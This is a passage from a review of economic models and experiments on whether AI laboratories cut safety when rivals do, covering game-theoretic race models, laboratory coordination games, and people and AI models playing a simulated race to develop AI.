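In the last row, one laboratory almost stops its capability research, and its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls by only about a quarter as much as it would if all three stopped, because the other two still cause a catastrophe more often than not. As under the product rule, removing one source of danger does less good while others remain.

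A voluntary agreement on the common rule would not hold in this model. At the slow pace that the rule requires, another month of delay reduces the total hazard by only 0.25 per cent, while a racing laboratory demands 8.3 per cent before it will wait, so each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. Because each laboratory chooses a single constant research share, it cannot punish a rival that breaks the agreement.

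### Better safety and faster racing

Laboratories in Gan's model partly offset any improvement in safety by going faster. If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive and nobody changes speed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 per cent. But the laboratories then raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, which raises the probability to 66 per cent and offsets about a quarter of the gain. For larger improvements, they offset up to a third.

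Firms speed up when the technology is safer because each month of delay then reduces risk by less, while the prize for finishing early stays the same.

Laboratories can also go faster when safety research is less productive, because they learn less from waiting. If safety research becomes 25 per cent less productive, the laboratories raise their research share to 95 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 89 per cent.

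Requiring more safety work has limits for the same reason. If every laboratory must devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, all three put the remaining 75 per cent into capability research and leave none for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if the laboratories also followed a common rule on speed. Gan therefore expected the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits, to reduce risk without slowing the race.

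These results describe how a laboratory responds when safety improves across the whole industry. They do not show whether a laboratory would cut its safety spending in response to a rival's cut, because laboratories in the model do not choose that spending.

Complete openness would slow the race without any rule. If every laboratory immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, so working faster would not help any of them win the prize. Each laboratory's research would also advance all the others equally, and each would take full account of the hazard its own work added. Gan found that the laboratories would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some work private, and their findings also reach foreign competitors.

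### Restraint backed by the threat of a race

The laboratories in Gan's model cannot react to one another during the race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in making AI safe or in preparing institutions for it, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

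There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. If either firm goes above it, both face the hazard of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold, so a firm that pauses above it remains dangerous until safety catches up. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, level with the threshold.

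A firm's profits rise with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate, β. If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains an extra 1 − *g* of capability per unit of time, and its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). Whether the extra growth is worth the danger depends on the hazard, λ.

If the hazard λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms prefer joint racing to joint pacing. A firm can also guarantee itself at least the payoff from joint racing by racing, whatever its rival does. Permanent pacing is therefore not an equilibrium.

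**Intermediate hazard.** If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both firms prefer joint pacing, but a firm whose rival will always race does best to race too. Racing and pacing are both equilibria.

**High hazard.** If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, a firm with a lead gains by slowing to the safe pace for a while, even if its rival will always race. The leader gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α but avoids a larger hazard until the rival catches up. Permanent racing is therefore not an equilibrium, but pacing is.

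For example, suppose the threshold rises at half the maximum speed of development, α is 2, β is 1 and the discount rate is 3. The boundaries between the three cases are then 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the formulas give these values for two firms that start level with it, as multiples of their initial profits per unit of time:

| Hazard | Both race forever | Both pace forever | Which can be an equilibrium |
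|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.1 | 0.32 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

In the middle row, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh gave an example with an equivalent hazard, in which one firm starts slightly ahead. If the rival will always race, the leader gets 0.345 from racing at once and 0.340 from slowing down until the rival catches up. If the rival will pace after catching up, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety and is the leader's better choice.

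In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the lagging firm races to catch up, and then both firms keep to the safe pace. The leader finds waiting worthwhile only if safety is not too far behind. Otherwise, the leader races on because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger.

The threat of a response can deter the first cut to safety. Fudenberg and Koh showed that with an intermediate hazard, firms can sustain pacing if each paces as long as both have paced, and races forever once either has broken away. A firm considering speeding up must then compare permanent pacing with a permanent race, and it does not speed up if it prefers pacing.

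When firms can watch and respond to each other, which they cannot do in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the tendency to match a rival can support restraint. This is the main theoretical objection to the view that competitors' responses to each other must lead them to neglect safety. When the hazard is high, pacing is a firm's best response even to a rival that would keep pacing whatever the firm did, so restraint does not depend on the threat that the rival will speed up too.

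The argument is weaker when the hazard is intermediate, because racing is then also an equilibrium. As in the example of tipping among five laboratories, the model has two equilibria and does not determine which one firms will reach.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because the threshold rises faster and a firm that stays level with it can advance almost as quickly as a reckless one. Yet even safety progress close to the maximum speed of development does not always rule out a race. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety leads laboratories to race faster, because when each month of safety research achieves more, less danger remains for further delay to remove.

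A higher hazard and greater patience also favour pacing. Unlike in Tan's model, the hazard can deter firms because a leader can reduce the danger by holding back. Fudenberg and Koh counted only the profits that firms would lose in a disaster. If firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

But cooperation between the firms is not always safe. For some values within the intermediate range, Fudenberg and Koh found an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing.

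### Hidden capabilities

The threat of a race is a weaker deterrent if a firm can speed up in secret. Fudenberg and Koh considered firms that develop systems internally and deploy them only after a fixed delay, *L*. Before deployment, a system earns no profits, creates no danger and is invisible to the rival. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces can gain a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival has any reason to respond. The rival cannot then close the gap, even by racing forever.

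When the hazard is low, pacing fails however short the delay is, and when the hazard is high, pacing can survive any delay. In between, pacing is possible only if the delay is short enough. In the example above, the formulas give a maximum delay of 0.61 units of time when the hazard is 0.9, but only 0.09 when the hazard is 0.6 and pacing is only slightly better than racing.

A firm that wants its rivals to hold back may therefore benefit from letting outsiders see its unreleased systems. Fudenberg and Koh suggested embedded evaluators, such as staff from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. An evaluator could help rivals learn of a secret acceleration sooner, even without the power to stop it. This requires less openness than Gan's proposal, in which laboratories publish the findings themselves, because rivals need to know only that a firm has sped up, not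 how.

Both firms in the model also know exactly where the safety threshold is. If they disagreed about what was safe, one firm might see its own development as pacing while the other saw it as racing and carried out the threat.

### Waiting for a rival to take the risk

A firm can also learn whether its own technology is safe by watching a rival, which gives it a reason to let the rival go first. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) studied two firms that can each release an AI product now or later. A release reveals whether the product is safe. If it is not, the firm pays for part of the damage and withdraws the product. A firm that waits can test its product privately, but the test may miss a fault.

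The two products may share faults because AI firms build on similar methods. A firm can then learn more from a rival's release than from its own test. But if the firm waits and the rival's product is safe, the rival keeps more than half the market after the firm enters.

For example, suppose both products are safe or both are unsafe, with a 20 per cent chance that they are unsafe. A safe product earns a total of 1 in each period, and an unsafe one costs 6.5. If both firms release at the same time, they share the profits or the costs equally. Later profits count as much as earlier ones. Choi and colleagues' formulas give the following expected payoffs to one of the firms, under two sets of conditions:

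| | Both release now | Rival releases now, firm waits | Firm releases now, rival waits | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test finds 65% of faults; first firm keeps 60% of the market | 0.15 | 0.32 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Test finds every fault; first firm keeps 90% of the market | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

In the first row, waiting is better whatever the rival does. Each firm would like the other to take the risk and reveal whether the technology is safe, so neither releases its product. Each earns 0.02, but would earn 0.15 if both released. This is free-riding on the information that early deployment would provide. A rival's haste makes waiting more attractive, because the firm that waits then gets this information without taking the risk.

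In the second row, testing provides all the information a firm needs, and going first brings a large advantage. A firm does best by matching its rival's choice to wait or release, so there are two equilibria. Each firm earns 0.40 if both wait but only 0.15 if both release. Choi and colleagues call the early release a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out".

In this model, a rival's early release encourages a firm to release early too, because the firm then bears half of the first period's expected loss instead of all of it, while the advantage of not arriving late stays the same. The firm becomes less careful even though the rival's release has not made the firm's own test any less effective. A larger first-mover advantage makes a race to the bottom more likely. Once the advantage is large enough, each firm releases early even if it expects its rival to wait.

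Such a race is also more likely when the products are more similar. If one product is safe, the other probably is too, so each firm expects competition later and has more to gain from entering first. When tests are poor, similarity strengthens the incentive to wait, because a firm can learn more about its own product from a rival's experience.

Choi and colleagues found that as a product seems more likely to be unsafe, competition first makes firms release it too early, then makes them wait too long, and finally has no effect, because firms would not release it early even if they coordinated.

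Choi and colleagues first measured these errors by the firms' joint profits, but the public's interests may differ. When a catastrophe would do great harm to society and later benefits do not count too heavily, welfare is highest if neither firm releases early. Waiting for a rival to go first may then hurt the firms but benefit everyone else. Making firms pay for more of the harm would bring their joint interests closer to the public's but would not remove the advantage of going first. Choi and colleagues therefore saw a case for regulators to restrict premature releases directly.

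## Laboratory games in which protection depends on others

The models so far assume that each actor works out its best response to the others. To test how people actually respond, economists have paid volunteers to play games with similar rules. None of the games in this section involves AI, and in most of them nobody can win at another player's expense, so they show how people react to others' cuts when there is no reason to hurry.

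### Weakest link

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested the weakest-link rule in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991) described their design in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates played several rounds without talking to one another. In each round, every player chose an effort from 1 to 7, then usually learned only the lowest effort in the group. Each player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort.

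| Player's own effort | Group's lowest effort is 7 | Group's lowest effort is 4 | Group's lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

No player in this game gains by cutting effort below everyone else's. When the others all choose 7, a player who drops to 6 earns $1.20 instead of $1.30. But if one player does drop to 6, perhaps by mistake or out of caution, the others' seventh unit of effort returns nothing instead of 20 cents, and it still costs them 10 cents. Each of them now earns $1.10 by staying at 7 and $1.20 by dropping to 6. A cut can therefore spread through the whole group even though the player who started it lost money.

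In the large groups, efforts varied widely at first and then fell quickly towards 1. The same people usually went on to play other versions of the game:

| Version | Group size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effort costs 10 cents a unit | 14–16 | 72% reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| Effort is free | 14–16 | 96% reached the highest effort by the fifth round |
| Effort costs 10 cents again | 14–16 | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
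| Same cost, same partner each round | 2 | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |
| Same cost, new partner each round | 2 | No clear trend |

Nearly everyone chose 7 when effort was free, which suggests that the players understood the game. But once effort had a cost again, the groups fell to the lowest effort level even faster than before, despite their shared experience of high effort.

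Large groups do worse because each player has to trust more people. Suppose the others each choose either 7 or 1. A player earns more by choosing 7 than by choosing 1 only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 50 per cent. A player with one partner therefore has to be more than 50 per cent sure of that person, while a player with fifteen others who choose independently has to be about 95 per cent sure of each one.

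Pairs that changed partners showed no improvement, so small group size was not enough by itself. Crawford thought that only players with a fixed partner were trying to influence their partner's later choices. If both players in a pair choose 1, each earns 70 cents. A player who moves to 7 earns only 10 cents in that round, but if the partner follows, both then earn $1.30, and one round of joint high effort makes up for that loss. In a group of sixteen, the same attempt fails if even one of the other fifteen stays at 1.

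Of the results in this section, these most closely match the theory behind Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim, because the return on effort falls when someone else cuts, and people respond by cutting too. The results are also more encouraging for two long-standing rivals than for a large number of competitors.

A cut does not spread in the same way when payoffs depend on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. Crawford also described experiments in which van Huyck and colleagues paid players, mostly in groups of nine, according to the group's median effort, with a penalty for being far from it. With three minor exceptions, every group settled within ten rounds on the median of its first round. One player in nine who cuts effort can do little to move the median, so the others have little reason to follow.

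### Voluntary contributions

Under the sum rule, people should in theory replace part of what others withdraw if each added contribution helps less than the last, and change nothing if each helps equally.

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, tested the case of equal additions with 44 students in Zurich. The students played once, in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a shared project, and every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member. If *g* is a player's own contribution and *G* is the group's total, the player earned

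$$20 - g + 0.4\,G.$$

Each token a player contributed therefore cost that player a net 0.6 tokens but returned 1.6 tokens to the group. A player who cared only about their own earnings would contribute nothing, whatever the others did.

Each student stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. In each group, the experimenters picked one student at random and used that student's answers to set the student's actual contribution, so everyone had a reason to answer truthfully. The game was played only once, so nobody could gain by encouraging the others to give more later.

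Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the exercise with 140 students and the same payoffs. Both experiments found similar types of player:

| Type of player | 2001 (44 students) | 2010 (140 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes more when others contribute more | 50% | 55% |
| Contributes nothing whatever others do | 30% | 23% |
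| Contributes more up to a point, then less | 14% | 12% |
| Other | 7% | 10% |

Economists call the first type conditional cooperators. In the terms used here, they shirk when others do, while those who never contribute are free-riders. A group can therefore under-invest for both reasons at once. Conditional cooperators also tend to favour themselves. In the 2001 experiment, only four of the 22 matched the others' average exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less.

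In the 2010 experiment, the students also played ten rounds, in new groups of four each time. Contributions began at an average of about 8 tokens and fell by about 0.6 tokens a round. Fischbacher and Gächter traced the fall to imperfect matching. A student's average stated contribution was approximately

$$0.956 + 0.425 \times \text{average contribution of the others}.$$

If everyone followed this rule and expected the others to repeat their last contribution, the average would fall from 8 tokens to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and would settle at about 1.7. The actual decline was slower because students changed their expectations gradually, giving more weight to their earlier beliefs than to what they had just seen.

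This decline happens because most people try to give a little less than they expect from others, and those expectations then fall too. No one has to make a deliberate cut to start it. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players who all followed the average rule, contributions fell in much the same way, even though none of the players was a complete free-rider. When the simulated players matched others exactly, contributions stayed close to 8 tokens.

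The students might instead have been slowly learning that they earned more by giving nothing. Fischbacher and Gächter doubted this, because Andreoni had found that contributions recovered when a game was restarted.

In the 2010 experiment, the average student would give about 4 tokens less if the others' average contribution fell by 10 tokens. The usual theories of giving have trouble explaining this conditional cooperation. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* notes that people who care about others' welfare, or who simply enjoy giving, should contribute the same amount in this game however much others contribute.

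Falling returns cannot explain this response, because a token always returned 0.4 to its owner. Fairness is a more likely reason, including people's reluctance to be taken advantage of, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the sucker effect. People may therefore copy a rival's safety cuts even when their own precautions are as useful as before. The experiments support the prediction that cuts spread, but not Emery-Xu and colleagues' explanation of why they spread.

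They also leave open what people do when others' cuts make their own contributions more valuable. Self-interest would then favour giving more, but fairness might favour giving less. Some players already behave partly as if contributions were substitutes. In the 2001 experiment, six students roughly matched the others' contributions up to 10 tokens, but gave less and less as those contributions rose further, so they would give more if the others cut from 20 tokens to 15.

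### Interdependent security

Other experiments are closer to Kunreuther and Heal's airline example, in which one player's precautions are worth less if another is careless. In *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, Hess, Holt and Smith (2007) studied a game with two equilibria, one with high security and high payoffs and one with low security. When players chose at the same time, they often failed to reach the better one. In *Interdependent security experiments*, Shafran likewise found that players rarely all paid for protection. It was slightly more common for everyone to pay in similar coordination games that did not involve reducing a risk.

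Hess and colleagues found that players invested more when they could prevent the largest single threat to themselves. The airline example suggests why. Screening cost 185 and was worth 200 if the partner also screened and 180 if it did not, so an airline should screen if it is more than 25 per cent confident that its partner will. If the partner's chance of passing on a bomb rises from 10 to 30 per cent, above the airline's own 20 per cent risk, screening is worth only 140 when the partner does not screen. The airline needs to be more than 75 per cent confident in that case.

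By the same logic, a laboratory that fears accidents has more reason to keep its own precautions if most of the danger it faces comes from its own systems.

Companies and governments make decisions in groups, which may behave differently from individuals. *Group cooperation under uncertainty* (Gong, Baron and Kunreuther, 2009) reports an experiment with 202 people in which individuals played against individuals and teams of three played against other teams. Each side decided whether to invest 45 units of an experimental currency to reduce its risk of a larger loss. Each unit was worth 2 cents to an individual and 6 cents to a team. Investing also reduced the other side's risk, though by less, and if both sides invested, neither faced any risk. In a second version, players received the average value of each outcome, so there was no uncertainty. Both versions were prisoner's dilemmas if players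 cared only about average payoffs.

Each game lasted ten rounds against the same opponent, and players typically completed about eight games. Teams were 48 percentage points less likely than individuals to invest when outcomes were certain, but 31 points more likely when outcomes were risky. The gap reversed because risk made individuals much less likely to invest and teams more likely to.

Gong and colleagues recorded many of the teams' discussions. When outcomes were certain, 13 of 14 teams accepted every suggestion not to invest. When outcomes were risky, 11 of 30 teams rejected such a suggestion at least once, most often because someone preferred the safer option. The researchers proposed that people do not want to be blamed for a loss after persuading their team to skip a precaution.

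The teams' caution may also have come partly from not working out the best strategy. At least one member saw that not investing always paid more in half of the teams with certain outcomes, but in only 17 per cent of teams in the risky version.

The results give some reason to hope that a committee would be more careful than an individual when its choices might lead to a disaster. But investment fell over the rounds. The analysis also compared overall investment rates, so it does not show how teams responded when their opponents stopped investing.

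### Leaders and communication

A leader might stop a decline by acting first. In Hess and colleagues' security game, players invested together more often when they could decide for themselves who moved first. A player who sees that another has already invested no longer has to guess whether they will. The result fits Varian's argument that an early and visible commitment can raise safety under the weakest-link rule.

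Setting an example is less rewarding in the contribution game. Suppose one member of a group of four gives three more tokens than before, at a net cost of 1.8 tokens. If the other three respond to the leader and to one another as the average student said they would, they give about 1.8 more tokens between them. The leader gets back only 0.7 tokens of this, which is less than the net cost, and so would need some other motive to set an example, such as concern for the group.

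Non-binding messages also help players coordinate. In *Al Qaida at the Bar*, a laboratory study of coordination in terrorist organisations, players coordinated successfully 11 per cent of the time when they could not communicate, 19 per cent when a leader could send messages to the group, and 27 per cent when all members could send anonymous messages to one another.

These findings suggest that regular contact among several AI companies would do more than announcements by one. They also suggest that contact alone may not be enough, particularly if a company gains by breaking its word.

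### What the games leave out

The main thing these games lack is a prize for the winner. In the weakest-link game, the first player to cut effort always loses money, whereas a competitor in a race that cuts safety moves faster and may gain even if all its rivals then do the same. The experiments may therefore understate how often someone would cut first in a race.

Sheremeta (2011), in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, had groups compete for a prize. Each group had one strong player, who valued the prize more, and two weak ones. When a group's performance depended on its best member, the strong players made most of the effort and the weak ones free-rode. When it depended on the worst member, almost nobody free-rode, and all the players made similar efforts. The rule for combining members' efforts thus affected behaviour much as theory predicts. But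 effort in these contests helped a group win, whereas safety work slows down the competitor that does it.

The players also had little at stake. In van Huyck and colleagues' weakest-link experiments, a player could earn about $6 to $35 in a typical two-hour session. A company's decisions may involve billions of dollars and pass through managers, boards and investors who want different things. Gong and colleagues' teams of three resemble such an organisation only slightly more than individual players do.

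Rare disasters are even harder to reproduce. People in these games learned the results after every round and could adjust. In the weakest-link game, they also knew the lowest effort exactly. A laboratory in a real race may not know that a rival has cut its safety testing, and years may pass before the cut causes any harm. If neglect carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster in each round, a careless group has an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten rounds safely, so most such groups would learn from experience that carelessness does no harm.

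## Simulated AI races played by people and by AI models

Unlike the weakest-link and public-goods experiments, simulated races give a prize to the player who gets furthest, and skipping precautions makes a player faster.

### A race in many rounds

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled an AI race as a series of development steps. In each round, a developer chooses safe or unsafe development. Safe development costs extra and moves the developer forward one step, while unsafe development moves it forward *s* steps, where *s* is more than 1. The developers earn a small benefit each round, and the first to finish also wins a large prize. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of losing everything it has earned, and one that is unsafe half the time has half that risk. Others may also discover the unsafe work in any round, and the developer then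 earns nothing for that round.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to imitate those that earn more. Suppose the race is short, so that the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Two unsafe developers finish *s* times as quickly as two safe ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. Both therefore do better by being safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1. When *s* is 1.5, this means a risk above 33 per cent. But safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is above 78 per cent, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. The developers face a dilemma when

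$$1-\frac{1}{s} < p < 1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

In this range, all the developers would earn more if they were all safe, yet unsafe behaviour takes over. With five developers per race, the upper limit rises from 78 to 94 per cent, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones. Below 33 per cent, the developers earn most when everyone is unsafe, although this calculation ignores harm to the public.

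Some developers in the model start out safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. An earlier draft, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), explains when this strategy survives. In a short race, a developer that is safe for even one round falls behind a rival that is always unsafe, and it loses the prize even if it retaliates immediately. In a long race, the earnings along the way matter more than the prize, so a developer that copies an unsafe rival loses only a little in the first round, and two developers that copy each other stay safe throughout. Copying does best when unsafe work is hard to detect. When detection is likely, always being safe does better, because a developer that turns unsafe in response may lose its own earnings too.

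In the main version of the model, an unsafe developer endangers only itself. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which an unsafe developer's disaster costs its rival part of the rival's earnings. In that version, a rival's carelessness lowers the return on a developer's own safety, as Emery-Xu and colleagues claim. Suppose the risk is 60 per cent and a disaster costs a safe rival half of what it has earned. A developer's own safety then cuts its expected loss from 60 per cent to zero if the rival is safe, but only to 30 per cent if the rival is unsafe. If a disaster cost both developers everything, a developer's own safety would not reduce its expected loss when the rival is unsafe.

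Sharing the loss made unsafe behaviour slightly more common in long races. It made almost no difference in short ones, because a safe developer facing an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has little left to protect.

### People in a two-company race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked people to play a version of this game online. Of the 471 people they recruited, 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other company. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. They could see each other's previous move and progress.

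If both players were safe, each earned 1 unit of game currency for the round. If both were unsafe, each earned 2. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

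The winner, but not the losers, then risked losing everything earned in the race. This risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a winner who had always been unsafe, and half that for one who had been unsafe in half the rounds.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that people's choices in a separate gambling task would predict how safely they played. Instead, after the first round, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, and their gambling choices did not predict their moves.

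The researchers added the group with a 10 per cent maximum risk later, and its members chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time. This difference is statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not after controlling for sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group but only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group.

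### When the players faced a dilemma

The payoffs show whether a pair of players had anything to gain from being safe together. In a race of average length, two players who are always safe each earn 9 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, or 59 in total. Two who are always unsafe would each earn 18 and 50, or 68, but may lose it all. If *r* is the maximum risk, each expects 68 × (1 − *r*). Mutual safety is therefore better when

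$$68\,(1-r) < 59, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad r > 13\%.$$

The next table gives a player's expected earnings when each side makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 5 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 5 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 5 | 12 |

At 10 per cent there is no dilemma, because unsafe development is the better choice whether the rival is safe or unsafe, and both players earn slightly more when both are unsafe than when both are safe.

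At 60 per cent, two players who are always unsafe each expect less than half of what two safe players earn. If players had to make the same choice in every round, the game would be a stag hunt, since each would do best by matching the other. But they can play safe in some rounds and unsafe in others. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe move in a nine-round race wins the whole prize, with a risk of less than 7 per cent. That move is worth about 103, compared with 59 for staying safe, so constant safety on both sides is not an equilibrium.

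People behaved much the same whether or not the game posed a dilemma. They chose the unsafe option in 64 per cent of rounds when it suited both players and in 56 per cent when it could cost them most of their expected earnings, so they do not seem to have followed the expected payoffs closely.

### Matching a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for what did predict people's moves, in an analysis they had not planned. It covers 2,888 moves by 338 people, from the second round onwards.

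The rival's previous move was the strongest predictor of a player's choice. An unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80 to 90 per cent (logistic regression coefficients of 0.61 to 0.64). A player who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time would choose it about 65 per cent of the time after an unsafe move by the rival. These figures apply to players who had just been safe, and the effect appeared larger for those who had just been unsafe.

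Players who were ahead also tended to play more safely than those who were behind. After a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. Despite the paper's title, the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for matching. The result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out how each player began. After a player's own unsafe move, a lead was instead associated with slightly more unsafe play.

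Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts that even likely winners will cut safety when a rival does. In the experiment, players who were ahead and players who were behind did not differ significantly in how they responded to a rival's unsafe move. This fits the prediction, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

Some of the apparent matching may come from differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance a regression that allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout the race. In that regression, the coefficient for the rival's previous move was only 0.28, which corresponds to odds about a third higher and narrowly missed statistical significance. They also cautioned that each move depends on everything before it, so the results are associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

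The experiment's main limit is that a rival's disaster cannot harm a player. It can therefore test whether people match a rival and fear falling behind, but not whether they free-ride on shared safety.

A rival's unsafe move lowers the return on safety by making the player less likely to win, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race. But it also gives the player a reason to hurry and perhaps a reason to feel resentful, and the experiment does not separate these motives.

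Private risk also makes losing unusually attractive. With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who are always unsafe each expect about 7 units. Against an always-unsafe rival, a player who is safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards stays half a step behind, faces no risk and earns 16.6 units in a nine-round race. In a real race to build a dangerous technology, the losing company or country might also suffer the disaster.

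### AI models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the same two-player game and compared them with the people in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Most were small, cheap models rather than their developers' strongest. Each model played against a copy of itself.

To find out what guided the players, Pham and colleagues trained one program for each AI model and one for the people to predict a player's next move. Each program used the player's own previous move, the rival's previous move, the gap between them, the level of risk and the round number. The last column of the table shows how much of the prediction came from the rival's previous move.

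| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Weight of the rival's previous move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but its rival's previous move did little to predict its next one. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people in how strongly the rival's previous move predicted its own, but it was unsafe less than half as often as they were. Even for people, all five facts together predicted moves only slightly better than chance, so most of the variation in their choices had other causes.

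The figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading. The model chose the unsafe option on almost every move when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was higher. Its rival was a copy that did the same, so the rival's previous move only reflected the level of risk. These choices also gave the two players the highest joint earnings at each level.

Several models responded to the risk more strongly than people did. Gemini 3 Flash always played unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, but did so only 54 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent. At its main setting, Fernández Domingos and Han's simulation of imitating players predicted unsafe rates of 99, 98 and 2 per cent at the three risk levels. Claude Opus 5 switched from unsafe to safe play about as sharply, but at a lower level of risk, while people made no such switch.

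People also played in more varied ways than any of the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the people. GPT-5-nano followed three mostly safe patterns 95 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 followed only two patterns, each beginning with safe moves by both players.

When a model plays against a copy of itself, it is hard to see how it would react to a rival's cut in safety, because two copies that start out safe and stay safe never face one. The study also measured how well the rival's previous move predicted a model's next move, which does not by itself show that the model copied it. The evidence that one player's cuts lead others to cut is therefore weaker for these models than for people.

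Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two OpenAI models:

| Number of players | GPT-5-nano: unsafe moves | GPT-5.4-nano: unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of rivals grew, although Armstrong and colleagues' basic race would predict such a decline. But the larger games also had different payoffs and longer instructions, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk.

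In these larger races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 20 per cent of its moves when it was leading or tied for the lead, and in 33 per cent when it was last. This pattern resembles the fear of falling behind that Fernández Domingos and Han described. GPT-5.4-nano's rates differed less, at 84 and 87 per cent respectively.

A few words of instruction could change a model's behaviour more than its position in the race did. Changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most willing to take risks raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. With the bolder descriptions, GPT-5-nano was less safe when leading than when last. Pham and colleagues pointed out that this could happen even if position had no effect, because a player that is often unsafe also tends to take the lead.

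A model can also make a valid move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. When the researchers presented the same game through different stories, the model's rate of unsafe play ranged from zero to about a third. The seven main models may have understood the game better, but they did not take the same test.

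### Expert role-play

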